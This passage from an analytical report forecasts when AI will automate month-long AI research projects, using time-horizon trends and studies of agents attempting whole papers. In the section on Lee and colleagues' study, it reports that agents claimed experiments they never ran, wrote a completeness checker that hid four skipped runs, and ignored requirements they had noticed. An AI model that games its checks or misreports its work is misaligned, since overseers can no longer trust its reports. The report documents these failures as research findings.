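| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn a company's own kind of work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

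The last four rows, which cover the additional demands, add up to about 12 months for Lifland, 8 for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. These totals are approximate because central estimates don't add exactly. So Lifland and Jurkovic expected reaching the longer horizon to take most of the time, while FutureSearch expected the additional demands to take nearly three times as long as reaching the horizon.

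FutureSearch was mainly concerned about feedback. In the original RE-Bench experiments, AI agents ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and the agents gained much of their score by adjusting the starting settings. This approach doesn't work without a scoring program. FutureSearch added that, over a long project, a system would also have to remember the conflicting wishes of dozens of people and notice when they changed. Lifland thought that a system that could do long, checkable projects would already have most of the skills for vaguer ones. But he acknowledged that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

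Measurements available in 2025 suggest that AI handles messy work later than tidy work but improves at both. Jurkovic compared the best success rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks and found that the messier ones lagged by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by 7 months for longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on the two groups rose at similar speeds, which supports the view that messiness delays AI rather than blocking it permanently. But they estimated that writing a good research paper is messier than even the messiest of METR's tasks, so the delay for research could be much longer.

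A project's length also does not determine how demanding it is in these ways. A repair to an enormous program may take only a day, while someone could spend a year labelling data without making any difficult decisions. Lifland came to put more weight on the second forecasting model because it estimates the demands directly, instead of raising the required horizon to allow for them. If he is right, a single project length is a poor summary of what AI still has to learn.

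### METR's model without a length

Thomas Kwa led METR's work on time horizons, but he left them out of the forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). His model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. He objected that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle that question.

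His model instead tracks the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. The share depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In a form equivalent to his, the share is

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

where E is the effective compute of the best AI system, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how fast the share rises. The curve has the same S shape as the one METR uses for time horizons. It approaches 100% but never reaches it.

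In the model, people do all the remaining tasks and never have to wait for the automated ones. If f is the share of tasks automated, the same number of people can get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. Kwa guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of tasks in January 2026, which gives a factor of 1.3 to 2. At 99%, the factor would be 100. Overall progress speeds up by much less, because research also needs computing power and extra labour brings diminishing returns.

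With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, f starts at 37.5% and v is about 0.35, so raising f to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that computing power initially grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 5, which together multiply effective compute by 13 a year. At that rate, the increase would take nearly six years. His full simulations let these rates change and give a median date in 2032.

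The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Kwa regards the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he ignores the later stages. This puts him closer to those who expect skills to carry over from shorter to longer work, though only for research up to roughly the human level. He calls the parameters educated guesses and doubts that anyone could test the model against earlier years, when AI automated very little research.

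A forecast that leaves out the threshold still depends on how long research tasks take, because v has to be estimated. One of Kwa's suggestions is to guess how task lengths are distributed and use time horizons to work out how many of the tasks AI can do, perhaps with a correction for the difference between tests and real work. Records of how long real projects take people would make that guess much better, especially for long projects, which determine how quickly the last few per cent of tasks are automated.

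### How the thresholds compare with human projects

If coding takes about half of a project's time, as it did in An's project, a system that meets a six-month threshold for coding could write the code for a research project that takes a person a year. The system might still be unable to choose the research question or interpret a confusing result.

Lifland's ten years on METR's scale equals six months of real work, which by researchers' own estimates would be enough for the coding in almost any single-author paper. His threshold therefore doesn't mean that AI has to complete a ten-year project before it can automate coding. Kokotajlo's threshold is one year on the same scale. Dividing it by Lifland's factor of 20 gives about 100 hours of real work, slightly less than the 118 hours experts spent on the prompting projects timed by Si and colleagues. Kokotajlo may not accept that factor, but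 the calculation shows why we can't read his threshold as a year-long research project.

The table compares the thresholds with human projects by length alone, without correcting for these differences.

| Threshold | Researcher-months | Success rate | Tasks and reference humans | Human work of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 0.1 to 0.2 | – | Research tasks | Less than a small prompting project (0.7) |
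| Kwa and colleagues | 1 | 50% | Software tasks, skilled outsiders | Between a small prompting project (0.7) and a biomarker study (1.8) |
| Ngo's one-month AGI | 1 | Beats most experts | All intellectual tasks, knowledgeable people | The same |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 | 80% | METR's tasks, skilled outsiders | Slightly less than a biomarker study (1.8) |
| Lifland, real work | 6 | 80% | Coding at an AI company, the best engineers | An's estimate for a doctoral project (about 6) |
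| Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | 12 | 80% | METR's tasks, skilled outsiders | Total labour behind a main-track paper (10 to 15) |
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 36 | 80% | METR's tasks, skilled outsiders | Highest estimate for the Transformer team (35) |
| Lifland, METR's scale | 120 | 80% | Extended METR tasks, skilled outsiders | More than three times that estimate |

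## How much does the chosen length change the forecast date?

If time horizons double every four months, requiring an AI system to handle twelve researcher-months of work instead of one moves the forecast date back by about 14 months. The choice of doubling time can matter more. For a project of six researcher-months, the fastest and slowest trends in METR's data give dates two years apart.

### The latest time horizons

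In March 2026 METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% figure is at the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure, and even slightly shorter horizons were very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model had nearly reached the top of the scale.

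METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, presumably at a 50% success rate. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Todd estimated it from Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities, so it is a partial check on METR's result.

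### Why the doubling times differ

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different years. METR's original data, on models from 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about 7 months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR did not retest models released before 2023, so its newer long-run trend combines old and new measurements.

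A later starting year captures any recent acceleration, but it leaves fewer models and relies more on long tasks that nobody has timed. ErnestScribbler notes that the human times for harder tasks may be too short if METR gave those tasks to stronger baseliners. This could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

Other estimates of the doubling time are close to 4 months. Newsroom America gives 4 months for METR's plot before the November update, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the updated version. The doubling time can also be calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam reports that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

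The November result also fits a 4-month doubling time best. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, nearly six months after METR evaluated Mythos Preview. If the horizon grew from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, it would have reached 28 hours by then with a 7-month doubling time, 43 hours with a 4-month one, and about 60 hours with an 89-day one. The working week reported for Astra is closest to 43 hours. The comparison is loose because 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed its tasks in between.

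By other measures, progress had already been faster than the 7-month trend. Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she had guessed 24 hours, to allow for faster growth, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

### From doubling times to dates

If growth is exponential, the waiting time depends on the number of doublings still needed:

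waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required length / current horizon)

One researcher-month is 10.4 times the 16-hour horizon. For the horizon to grow to that length takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months per doubling. The table shows the same calculation for longer projects, starting from 16 hours in mid-March 2026.

| Required length at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
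|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-month | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3 researcher-months | May 2027 | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| 6 researcher-months | August 2027 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 12 researcher-months | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |

If we start instead from 40 hours in early September 2026 and use the 3.6-month doubling time, the forecast date is April 2027 for a one-month project, October 2027 for three months, January 2028 for six and May 2028 for twelve. These are all within about two months of the dates in the 4-month column, so the newer results change the forecasts little.

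Even the slowest column gives earlier dates than forecasters expected in 2025. Kwa and colleagues' original trend reached one month in about 2030, two years later than the table's March 2028. Both use the same doubling time, but the table's date is earlier because AI systems reached 16 hours sooner than the original trend predicted.

### How much each uncertainty matters

Each doubling takes the same time on an exponential trend, so being wrong about project length by a given factor shifts the forecast date by the same amount, however long the project is. If a project takes ten times as long as a forecaster assumed, the length of project AI can complete must double another 3.3 times. The next table compares this with other uncertainties.

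| Change | Doublings | Months at 89 days per doubling | Months at 4 months per doubling | Months at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project length of 6 researcher-months instead of 2 | 1.6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Project length of 12 researcher-months instead of 1 | 3.6 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Tenfold error in project length | 3.3 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.4 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
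| Error of 2.3 times in the current horizon | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Bottom to top of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 11 | 15 | 25 |

At four months per doubling, the forecast date shifts by only about half a year between researchers' usual estimates of two and six researcher-months. A good survey of working hours would therefore narrow the forecast only modestly. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon alone could shift the date by more than a year.

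Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the forecast date nearly three quarters as far as a tenfold error in project length would. The 50% horizon of Mythos Preview is 5.2 times its 80% horizon, so the stricter requirement has the same effect as making every project 5.2 times as long. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so the delay should be about the same for every length in the table. At four months per doubling, a one-month horizon at 80% would arrive in February 2028 and a twelve-month horizon in spring 2029.

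### Starting from real work

Measurements of real work give a much shorter current horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for tasks inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

These figures should be compared with a threshold for real work, such as Lifland's six months for automating coding at 80% success. Going from 16 minutes to six months takes 11.9 doublings, which would end in autumn 2030 if they started in October 2026 and took four months each. Lifland's equivalent threshold on METR's scale is ten years. Reaching it from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours takes 12.7 doublings and ends in mid-2030. The two dates are close because the gap Naam finds between test tasks and OpenAI's work, a factor of 33, is not far from Lifland's guess of 20.

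This agreement depends on horizons growing as fast for real work as for test tasks, and Naam argues that they grow much more slowly for real work. OpenAI reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to these four figures, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

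At that rate, the 80% horizon would take about 18 years to reach six months of real work. Four success rates are a very poor basis for such a long forecast, and both 80% horizons fall outside the range of task lengths used for the fit. But the calculation shows that progress at 50% success doesn't necessarily carry over to higher success rates.

### Will AI automate months-long projects by mid-2028?

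Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In a note, they extend the three-month doubling time since 2024 to tasks that take an expert several months, but they don't specify a success rate.

The 27 months from March 2026 to June 2028 allow nine doublings at their rate of one every three months. The table shows the horizons that would result at this rate and at slower ones.

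| Doubling time | 50% horizon in June 2028 | 80% horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49 researcher-months (about 4 years) | 9.5 researcher-months |
| 4 months | 10 researcher-months | 2 researcher-months |
| 7 months | 1.4 researcher-months | About 6 working days |

At 50% success, the claim by Chan and colleagues is much more cautious than their trend, which would pass three researcher-months in mid-2027. At 80% success, the trend gives a project length of nine or ten months, which is closer to what they describe. A 4-month doubling time still supports the claim at 50% success but gives only two months at 80%, the bottom of the range researchers report for a publishable project. A 7-month doubling time supports the claim only if a six-week project counts as months long.

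The November figures give a horizon of about 15 researcher-months by mid-2028. If the 80% horizon were again about a fifth as long, it would be about three months. The date is therefore plausible for test tasks, though at the 80% success rate it leaves little room for progress to slow. But Chan and colleagues' calculation covers only whether AI can complete tasks of this length, and they draw a conclusion about automating research projects.

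### If growth is not exponential

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take

waiting time = D × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The next table starts from 16 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. With a q of 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their faster scenario. With a q of 1.1, each takes 10% more.

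| Required length at 50% success | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-month | March 2027 | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 3 researcher-months | July 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| 6 researcher-months | October 2027 | March 2028 | October 2028 |
| 12 researcher-months | December 2027 | July 2028 | May 2029 |

This changes the date by only three months for one month of work, but by 17 months for twelve months of work, because the changes accumulate over more doublings. For Lifland's ten years on METR's scale at 80% success, the dates range from summer 2028 to about the start of 2034.

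The required length also matters less if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the left-hand column, the forecast dates for project lengths of one month and twelve months are only nine months apart. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by July 2029.

The AI Futures Model has a parameter of this kind. Kwa has pointed out that changing it can move the date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project replied that, with his own settings, a purely exponential trend gave 2035. He also noted that the model allows slower-than-exponential growth, which could delay the date indefinitely.

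The historical data don't settle whether growth will stay exponential. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no sign of growth levelling off. But a trend can look exponential for a long time after it starts to bend.

One argument for faster growth is that AI now helps to improve AI, as METR concluded from its investigation of Anthropic. If so, better systems should keep shortening the doubling time. The evidence is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the company's acceleration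 to higher spending and other inputs. Growth driven by spending would slow when budgets rose more slowly.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before, as companies put more computing power into reinforcement learning. Companies can't keep increasing this training so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their spending. The 3.6-month doubling time from November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

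Time horizons could also grow faster without any change in the underlying rate of progress. If difficulty barely rose between one-month and one-year tasks, as Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, AI systems would move quickly from one length to the other, and the choice between those two thresholds would hardly affect the forecast date. METR's tasks are still too short to show whether difficulty levels off in that range.

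## Can an AI that handles month-long tasks do a month-long research project?

An AI system that handles month-long test tasks would probably still fail at many month-long research projects. In 2026, AI agents rewrote a large program in 11 days, a job that the program's creator thought would take a small team a year. But in two studies where agents worked on scientists' own research questions, none of the resulting papers met the standard the scientists had set.

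A forecast that goes directly from a one-month time horizon to one-month research projects assumes that tasks that take humans equally long are about equally hard for AI. This is false across very different kinds of work. One of METR's researchers reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. The assumption might still hold within AI research, and the most direct test is to give an AI system a whole project.

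### A paper that passed workshop review

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, takes a broad theme and produces a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines existing language models. The system proposes ideas and discards any that are too close to published work. It then writes code for several versions of an experiment, continues from the most promising version, and writes up and reviews the results.

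The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 on the limitations of deep learning. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as agreed in advance, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

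This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for ICLR's main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

Peer review is also a noisy test of research ability. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

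AI systems have contributed to main-conference papers too, but with more human help. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, comes closest to being an exception. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted Zochi's paper in 2025, after people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper accepted as a main talk at the ALIFE 2026 conference. Researchers thoroughly checked the work and edited the manuscript for that paper, and they describe the AI system as their tool.

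### Two questions graded by the people who had studied them

To get a stricter judgement, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the original authors review the results. The first was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

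Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, graphics chips for experiments and full access to the web. People intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

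The agents ran into trouble when they had to test those hypotheses. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal workings offered no useful signal. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours.

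Feedback didn't fix either project. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the projects needed better experiments or a fresh start. Both projects ended with more than half of their model credits unspent.

Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate. A system that succeeded at half of all such projects would fail two out of two a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have affected the study's design or interpretation. The detailed record of the agents' work is therefore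 more informative than the two scores.

The budget was small as well. At the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer, $3,000 pays for about 21 hours of work, while the original authors spent months on their papers. Because the agents left so much unused, Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more resources would have helped. But when they repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for its larger experiments. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data, but many of the other faults recurred.

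### A larger test with newer models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. The papers cover subjects such as plasma physics, quantum computing and scientific machine learning, and all the work could be done on a computer. Nine agents attempted every project, with no time limit and up to five rounds of restarts to improve their work. They took about 14 hours per paper on average.

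Of the 135 papers, none met all the conditions, 114 failed an integrity check, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problems in their final papers, perhaps because they had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work. The main agent caught five cases of invented or misreported results.

A paper failed if it missed a single condition. Nearly every paper lacked some required files or records that a journal might never ask for, such as a dated plan. However, 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. Nobody has done these projects by hand yet, so we don't know how many human papers would pass.

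A more lenient standard shows where newer models have improved. For each model, the table gives the number of papers, out of 15, that met at least 90% of the conditions in each group.

| Model | Integrity | Complete paper, code and records | Scientists' conditions for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 8 | 4 |

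GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at delivering everything the task required, but only slightly better at satisfying the scientists. It was also the judge, and may have favoured its own papers. With only 15 projects, a difference of one paper means little, but Opus 4.8's poor results suggest that Kirgis and colleagues would get better work if they repeated their test with the newest models.

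Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule and then wrote a program that checked for completeness against the same schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on without trying to fix the problem, much as the agents in the smaller study had.

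Some systems seem to do better when AI reviewers judge them by general standards. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers outscored the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. But the system started from the problem statements and code of papers that these conferences had accepted, so people had already chosen the questions. One of the two AI reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, also recommended accepting early drafts from the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

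Even AI reviewers rate the work lower when the agent also chooses the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chose its own questions and finished five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and for how widely the findings would apply.

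### Projects in which people kept steering

Agents have also worked on longer projects in which people occasionally changed the direction. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent redesigned an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. It tested roughly a hundred changes one at a time, using 2,400 hours of GPU time. Most of the ten weeks went to queueing and training, because the agent submitted one job and then stopped until that job finished. The calendar time is therefore a poor guide to how long the project would take a person.

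The agent chose each change, wrote the code and interpreted the result. Safdar and Saadeldin intervened seven times after the initial brief. They gave the agent access to published research, told it to try bolder ideas when progress stalled, and suggested five example directions, all of which it adapted. The final network was usable but worse than the best existing designs on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

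About 80% of the improvement on a smaller test came from one early change. Dozens of later attempts achieved little until the researchers expanded what the agent could do. They attribute much of this lack of progress to their rule that the agent should keep a change only if it immediately improved the score. The rule excluded any idea that needed several steps before the score improved, so the same model might have produced better research with a better procedure.

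OpenAI's measurements cover much shorter tasks. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If OpenAI's 35% success rate for tasks of this length counts those that needed intervention, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without help. Even if an intervention takes only a minute, someone has to notice that it is needed.

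The table summarises the attempts at whole projects.

| Study | Model | Time and budget | Human help | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | Existing models from several companies | – | Theme, selection of the best outputs | Workshop reviewers | 1 of 3 papers above the threshold |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 days, $3,000 in credits | Question, bug fix, extra day, request for a clearer draft | Authors of the original papers | 0 of 2 accepted |
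| Kirgis and colleagues, repeat | GPT-5.6 Sol | Just over 2 days, $3,000 in credits | Question | Kirgis and colleagues | Similar faults |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine models | About 14 hours on average, no limit | Question and conditions for success | GPT-6 Astra, using the scientists' conditions | 0 of 135 met every condition |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | One language model | About 10 weeks, 2,400 chip-hours | Brief and seven interventions | Accuracy on image tests | Usable, but below the best designs |

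### A year of programming in 11 days

Agents have been much more successful at some programming jobs that would take people longer than a typical paper. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a set of tools he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the job took 11 days and about $165,000 in model use, and quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year. For a team of three engineers, that is 36 person-months, more than twice the 10 to 15 estimated earlier for a main-track paper.

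The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the steps. Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 agents, which translated all 535,496 lines in about two days. Each batch of code went through two further reviews for faults before the agents saved it. The result wouldn't compile into a working program at first, and the agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

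In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His one-year estimate is also a guess. But people are using the new program. Anthropic put it into its own coding tool in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his installed copy of the tool.

The Bun project had 55 times as much money for model use as each agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. It was also led by an expert who knew the old program well. Both differences make the comparison with research less fair, although the Opus 4.8 agents didn't spend their full budget.

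### Work that is cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains results like this by two features of a task: whether an agent can check its progress easily and cheaply, and how much the task depends on new ideas. Progress on translating Bun was easy and cheap to check, and the task needed few new ideas, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and error messages showed the agents where to look next.

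When work is easy to check, AI companies can train their models on it using automatic scores, and an agent can use the same kind of score while it works. The agent can write its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks the agent's ability to check its own work matters more than the company's ability to check it during training. Even for the easiest tasks, though, he expects the horizon at 90% reliability to be far shorter than the horizon at 50%.

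Greenblatt's own trials offer a more direct comparison, because he used a similar setup for different kinds of work. He estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large programming projects, but made only a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress on an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised. On the research task, they struggled to find good ideas, choose between them and decide how long to spend on each. The gap is large, though it rests on his own estimates for tasks he doesn't disclose.

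The table applies his distinction to the stages of a research project. Most of the results come from the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

| Stage | Cheap to check? | New ideas needed | How agents have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No | Many | Low novelty in the papers where an agent chose |
| Reading the literature | Partly | Few | Good reviews, but few references in the final papers |
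| Designing experiments | Rarely | Some | Sensible hypotheses, tested on small or hand-picked data |
| Writing code for a precise design | Usually | Few | Completed without help |
| Running small experiments | Usually | Few | Hundreds completed |
| Interpreting results | Rarely | Some | Drew broad conclusions from a few failures |
| Changing direction | No | Many | Never restarted a failing project |
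| Writing the paper | Format only | Few | Dense text, over the page limit |

Research is also harder for AI agents when the experiments are expensive. Much of a prompting study is easier because it can use a cheap benchmark. A change to how a company trains its largest model may need few ideas but an extremely expensive test. Greenblatt thinks most machine learning research at AI companies either needs expensive tests or takes considerable judgement. Building tools for researchers and speeding up existing code are closer to the work that agents do well.

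The distinction doesn't explain every failure. Few checks are easier than counting pages, yet both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the conference's page limit. The agents were given the limit at the start but lost track of it over several days. Long projects can therefore be hard simply because there is more to remember.

### What a month on METR's scale leaves out

METR's tasks share some of the features that made the Bun project suitable for AI. They are self-contained, and most are scored automatically, which makes them similar to the tasks companies use for training. The METR researcher who reported the shorter horizons for computer use calls it "fraught" to speculate about what a horizon of months or years would mean.

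People who spend months on a project usually get advice along the way, as MATS fellows do from their mentors, but no task in METR's collection involves interacting with a person. So if a system had a three-year horizon, we wouldn't know whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's guidance.

An agent may not benefit from guidance as much as a student does. Greenblatt expects large gains from 15 minutes of human advice a day, but finds agents only moderately good at using it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers but responded mainly to the minor points.

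Reliability is another difficulty. METR's researcher points out that some tasks are worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. He also expects failures to get more complicated as tasks get longer. A system with twice the time horizon might need half as many corrections, but each could take a person longer. In research, someone might have to repeat most of an experiment to discover that its conclusion is wrong.

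### Splitting projects into short tasks

It may not matter whether AI can complete a project the way a person would. A laboratory could divide the work into short tasks, run many of them at once and keep the best results. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might speed up research without fully automating projects like the ones they tested. Greenblatt argues that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could greatly accelerate it. People would supply the ideas, and agents might then do months of work on their own.

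The Bun project supports this, since none of its agents had to hold the whole program in mind. Yamada and colleagues also found that the AI Scientist's papers improved when it ran more experiments, at least according to their automated reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases, all involving a fixed score, in which agents beat a human baseline. In one of them, agents sped up the training of a small language model.

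Someone still has to divide up the project. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, researchers at OpenAI decide what needs to be done and give bounded pieces to many agents, which do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement. Its agents have run experiments for more than 20 hours without help, but the researcher sets the plan, reviews progress and confirms that the findings are new. The paper warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan is vague.

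The network-design project shows what can go wrong when a project is divided poorly. Safdar and Saadeldin split it into about a hundred short experiments, each with a clear score, and the agent completed them competently. But their procedure discarded a research direction at its first disappointing result, and a good direction may look worse than the current one for several experiments before it looks better.

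Running many complete attempts avoids this problem, but the attempts would tend to fail for the same reasons. If each had a 10% chance of producing a good paper and they were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one good paper 65% of the time. With shared causes of failure, the chance would be lower. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and more attempts wouldn't have helped with those.

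The laboratory would also have to recognise the good paper. On ICLR papers from 2025, the automated reviewer built by Yamada and colleagues accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. If 10 out of 100 AI-written papers were good and the reviewer made errors at the same rates, it would pass about 8 good papers and 47 poor ones, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good. Human experts would have to read all 55, or the laboratory would risk building on false results.

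A better automatic reviewer would make this strategy much more effective and could also help train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues were encouraged that the reviewers rejected their agents' drafts, but both papers were poor, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

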